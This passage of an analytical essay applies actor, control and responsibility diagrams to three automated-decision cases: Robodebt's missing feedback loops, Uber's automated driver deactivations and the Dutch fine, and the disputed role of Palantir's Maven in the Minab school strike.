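Like the appeal officer in Marta's city, the tribunal makes decisions that affect only the people who appeal. The Federal Court could rule on the method itself, and Human Services recalculated the Masterton debt hoping to end the case before the court did so. An agency that can drop the cases it expects to lose controls part of its own feedback, and a list of appeal rights would not show this.

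The Ombudsman's 2017 report made matters worse. Human Services contributed a good deal to the report, which concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited it as proof whenever anyone criticised the scheme.

The warnings did have a channel. The law required the head of Social Services to take relevant tribunal decisions into account when applying policy, and agreements between the departments obliged Human Services to pass on cases that raised significant legal questions. A diagram drawn from these documents would have shown an arrow from the tribunal to the policy department, but only the history of actual cases shows how little information was passed on. Human Services did refer one tribunal decision in 2018, which led to the Clayton Utz draft. But according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*,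 Social Services did not urgently tell Human Services about that advice.

A manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, even with a branch of 400 people. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager had not read the 2014 legal advice either. Shared equally, the decisions come to about 33 a year for each person. The staff had other work, but the figure suggests that the obstacle was organisation more than volume. A map of actors and tasks would have shown that nobody was assigned to pick out the rulings that affected every debt.

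Several recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) would fill such gaps. The *Report* recommends that the agencies have systems for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bringing them to senior officials. It also recommends that lawyers finalise draft advice within three months, or that the agency document why they did not. Frontline staff would have a way to send feedback to managers, who would have to review it. Staff had raised concerns from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who had reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing, and others who felt silenced.

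The timing of the reviews shows the effect of the missing feedback most clearly. The Commission thinks the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. The Australian Government's response to the report lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the two later programmes, so about 81 per cent of the reviews came after the beginning of 2017.

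#### Who was responsible

A responsibility diagram would need several kinds of line here. The software caused wrong debts but could not be to blame for them. The Commonwealth has paid compensation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) examined whether six people referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, considering only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. It found that two senior public servants had done so and cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

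Being cleared of corruption settles only one line in the diagram for each of the four. An official can fail in a duty to pass on legal advice without being corrupt. The diagram is useful here mainly because it keeps readers from treating the anti-corruption finding as a verdict on every kind of responsibility.

### Uber's driver deactivations

Uber drivers find passengers through its app, so they lose that income as soon as Uber deactivates their accounts. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to the authority's statement, quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them, and deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. "There was no human assessment here," the statement says. The authority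 also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation, and says Uber has since stopped the violations.

According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 171 French drivers went to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained on their behalf to CNIL, the French data protection regulator. Reports often mention 171 complaints, but this was a collective complaint, which CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates to 2020. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

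Uber calls the fine disproportionate. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers only low ratings in one year, so it does not measure how many drivers lost income while suspended for suspected fraud.

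The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) confirmed in November that Uber has appealed. The outcome is uncertain. PPC Land cites an analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced.

#### One label for four decisions

The authority's findings amount to "human out of the loop". Uber's reply, which cites human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension, seems to describe a human in the loop. Both descriptions could be true of different decisions, so a map separates the decisions by what triggered them and how they affected the driver. The regulators' column follows CNIL's summary, which is more precise about which deactivations were temporary.

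| Trigger | Effect on the driver | What the regulators found | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary suspension | Software alone decided | Suspensions were usually brief |
| Suspected fraud | Permanent deactivation | Not among the findings in CNIL's summary | A person reviewed every case |
| Low ratings | Temporary suspension | Software alone decided | No separate reply in Reuters' report |
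| Persistently low ratings | Permanent deactivation | Software alone decided | Never automated |

Only the last row contains a direct contradiction. In its reported answer on suspected fraud, Uber addresses how long the suspensions lasted but does not claim that a person checked them beforehand. If the appeal depends on whether software alone suspended people, the logs should settle that question. Whether a brief suspension affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply is a legal question that a diagram cannot answer.

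#### Where a human review would have had to sit

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that such decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". Because the review comes first, it belongs on the map between the software's flag and the deactivation, at the stage of choosing. Mills & Reeve draw a different lesson, that a person should be available to step in when someone feels that the automation has been unfair, which describes a review after the decision. A driver who earns €150 a day would still lose €600 if such a review took four days to lift a mistaken suspension.

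Reviewing a case beforehand also has a drawback, because a driver who is cheating can continue until somebody looks at it. Uber could limit the harm by withholding only the disputed fare, instead of suspending the whole account, until a reviewer has decided.

Even at the right point in the process, a review is useful only if it includes the driver's explanation. The fraud software, for example, flagged trips it classified as unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A reviewer who sees only the route and the flag will probably accept the flag, but the driver may know that the road was closed or that the passenger asked to stop at a pharmacy.

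A Dutch court had reached much the same view in 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the case of four drivers whom Uber had permanently deactivated for fraud. Uber said its software only took the initial step and two employees in its risk team made the final decision. Under internal rules, these employees had to look at facts beyond the software's output. On an actor-task map, this entry would look stronger than the one for Marta's caseworker because it would have two named reviewers with a duty to investigate.

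The Amsterdam Court of Appeal still treated three of the four decisions as solely automated, because Uber had not explained how the employees influenced them and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. The fourth driver had been given a personal interview, which made real human involvement plausible. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) summarises the court's view of the reviews as "only a symbolic act". Those decisions were about permanent deactivation for fraud, the row of the table that CNIL's summary of the new fine does not cover.

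Low ratings are a harder case because the information comes from passengers. No single passenger makes the decision, but their combined ratings can lead to a driver losing the job. A reviewer who sees only the average cannot tell a rude driver from one who works late nights among drunk passengers. The regulators' published summaries do not identify the person or team that chose the rating below which the software acted, so that cell of the map is empty.

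#### What a control diagram adds

A loop diagram of the system shows a weakness that is missing from the regulators' summaries. The software learned about drivers from their trips and ratings, and deactivation ended both. If it wrongly removed a good driver, no later trip could reveal the mistake, just as a defendant in jail cannot show that they would have come to court. Temporary suspensions were less of a problem, since the driver returned and produced new data. After a permanent deactivation, the mistake could be corrected only if the driver disputed it, and the dispute helped other drivers only if someone passed the result to whoever set the thresholds. It is unclear from the public documents whether anyone did.

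The regulator forms another, much slower loop. The drivers' organisation complained in 2020, the practices ended in 2022, and the fine followed in 2026. A fine this large may deter other companies, but it came too late to restore anyone's account.

It also matters which decisions the diagram covers. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a claim before the Dutch courts, a foundation argues that Uber also breaks the ban on automated decisions when software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. These are still allegations. But a driver can lose much of the same income without being deactivated if the software offers them few rides, so a diagram that covered only deactivation would miss a decision that may matter as much to drivers.

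### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The US military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help find and organise targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

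The accounts of how this happened have very different standing.

| Statement | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI led to the strike | Press reports citing US officials, according to Newsweek | Reported; the Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November 2026 |
| There is no evidence that the software was at fault | Palantir, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) | A denial by an interested party |
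| Maven was running Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic | Press reports | Reported; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had in this strike |
| A human makes the final decision | Amodei, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) | A general statement, which does not identify who approved this strike |

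#### What the label leaves open

If a person approves each target, the system is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and has a human in the loop, whether the officer studies recent images for an hour or clicks through a list.

An analyst cannot tell from the pace of the campaign which of these is closer to the truth. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many officers may have shared the work. Twenty officers working in parallel around the clock would have had almost 29 minutes for each target. Staff could also have prepared and examined much of the list before the war began, or spent far less time on some targets than on others. To judge how much scrutiny the approval involved, the analyst needs the record for this target rather than an average.

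#### The lines that nobody outside can draw

A map of the strike would start long before the approval, with the people who collected images, the people who kept the entry for each site up to date, and the people who checked targets against lists of protected places such as schools. The public record gives almost none of the entries. An analyst who tried to connect the actors would have to leave out at least these lines:

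- **From the outdated information to the target list.** Officials have reportedly blamed old intelligence, but the public does not know which entry was out of date, who had the task of updating it, or whether anyone had newer images.
- **From the software to the choice of target.** Maven may have proposed the site, ranked it, or only displayed what an analyst had entered. A language model might have summarised a file or had no part at all.
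- **From the warnings to the approver.** The reports do not establish who gave the warnings, who received them, and whether any of those people could stop the strike.
- **From the list to the approver.** Nobody outside knows what the officer saw, how long they had, or what would have happened if they had not responded.

Given these gaps, the competing statements may all be true, even though they seem to contradict one another. If someone recorded the building as a military site years earlier and nobody corrected the entry, the software could have displayed it exactly as designed, just as the spacecraft that cut its engines too early had no broken part. Palantir could then truthfully say that its software had not failed, officials could blame old intelligence, and a human could still have made the final decision.

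"Over-reliance on AI" is similarly hard to assess. If the approver received a warning and followed the system anyway, that would be automation bias. If the warning never reached the approver, the fault lay in the missing connection, and training them to be more sceptical would not have helped.

For the same reason, a responsibility diagram of the strike would be premature. Only one role is clear from the public statements, that of the human who makes the final decision. A diagram showing only this approver would encourage readers to blame them, as in Elish's moral crumple zones, before anyone had shown what they could have known.

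### What the diagrams added

The diagrams added few facts about Robodebt. The Royal Commission worked without them, and its overview already describes the averaging, the shift in the burden of proof and what happened to each warning. The map makes the manual and automated versions easier to compare by putting them side by side, and it shows that they had the same default. The control diagram prompts the reader to ask who received each warning and what that person could change. A reader could ask this without the diagram, but might not do so for every warning.

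The methods were more useful in the Uber case. News reports generally described one practice, automated deactivation, and one dispute about whether people took part. Separating triggers from effects showed that the accounts flatly contradicted each other on only one kind of decision. Following the arrows in the diagram also showed that a permanently deactivated driver stops producing the evidence that could prove the software wrong. A reader who knew the research on bail might have noticed this without a diagram.

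The diagrams of the Minab strike showed only which information is missing, and reporters were already asking about much of it. Their main use is to prevent a premature conclusion. They also give anyone demanding the Pentagon's findings a list of specific records to request, such as the history of the target's entry and the log of who approved it.

All of these diagrams also benefit from hindsight, as Enbergs and colleagues' analysis of the Dutch childcare scandal did. The missing arrow from the tribunal to the policy department is easy to draw once an inquiry has explained that the rulings did not reach the department. An analyst in 2015 might have worked from the proposal to Cabinet, which did not mention averaging, in which case the map would have had no row for the task that caused the harm. To find that task, the analyst would have had to ask the staff designing the scheme how the software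 would turn an annual figure into a fortnightly one.

There appears to be no published study that compares assessments of decision systems made with and without such diagrams. The nearest evidence is Leveson and Thomas's claim in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA found every cause of harm that older methods of hazard analysis found, and many more. Those comparisons are between whole methods, so they cannot show how much the diagram contributes. The claim also comes from the method's developers.

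A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same documents about a scheme that an inquiry later examined. One group would also get a blank map and instructions for drawing a control diagram. The researchers would then count the inquiry's findings that each group anticipated, the problems it raised that the inquiry did not confirm, and the hours it took. The participants would have to be unfamiliar with the case, so most Australians could not be tested on Robodebt.
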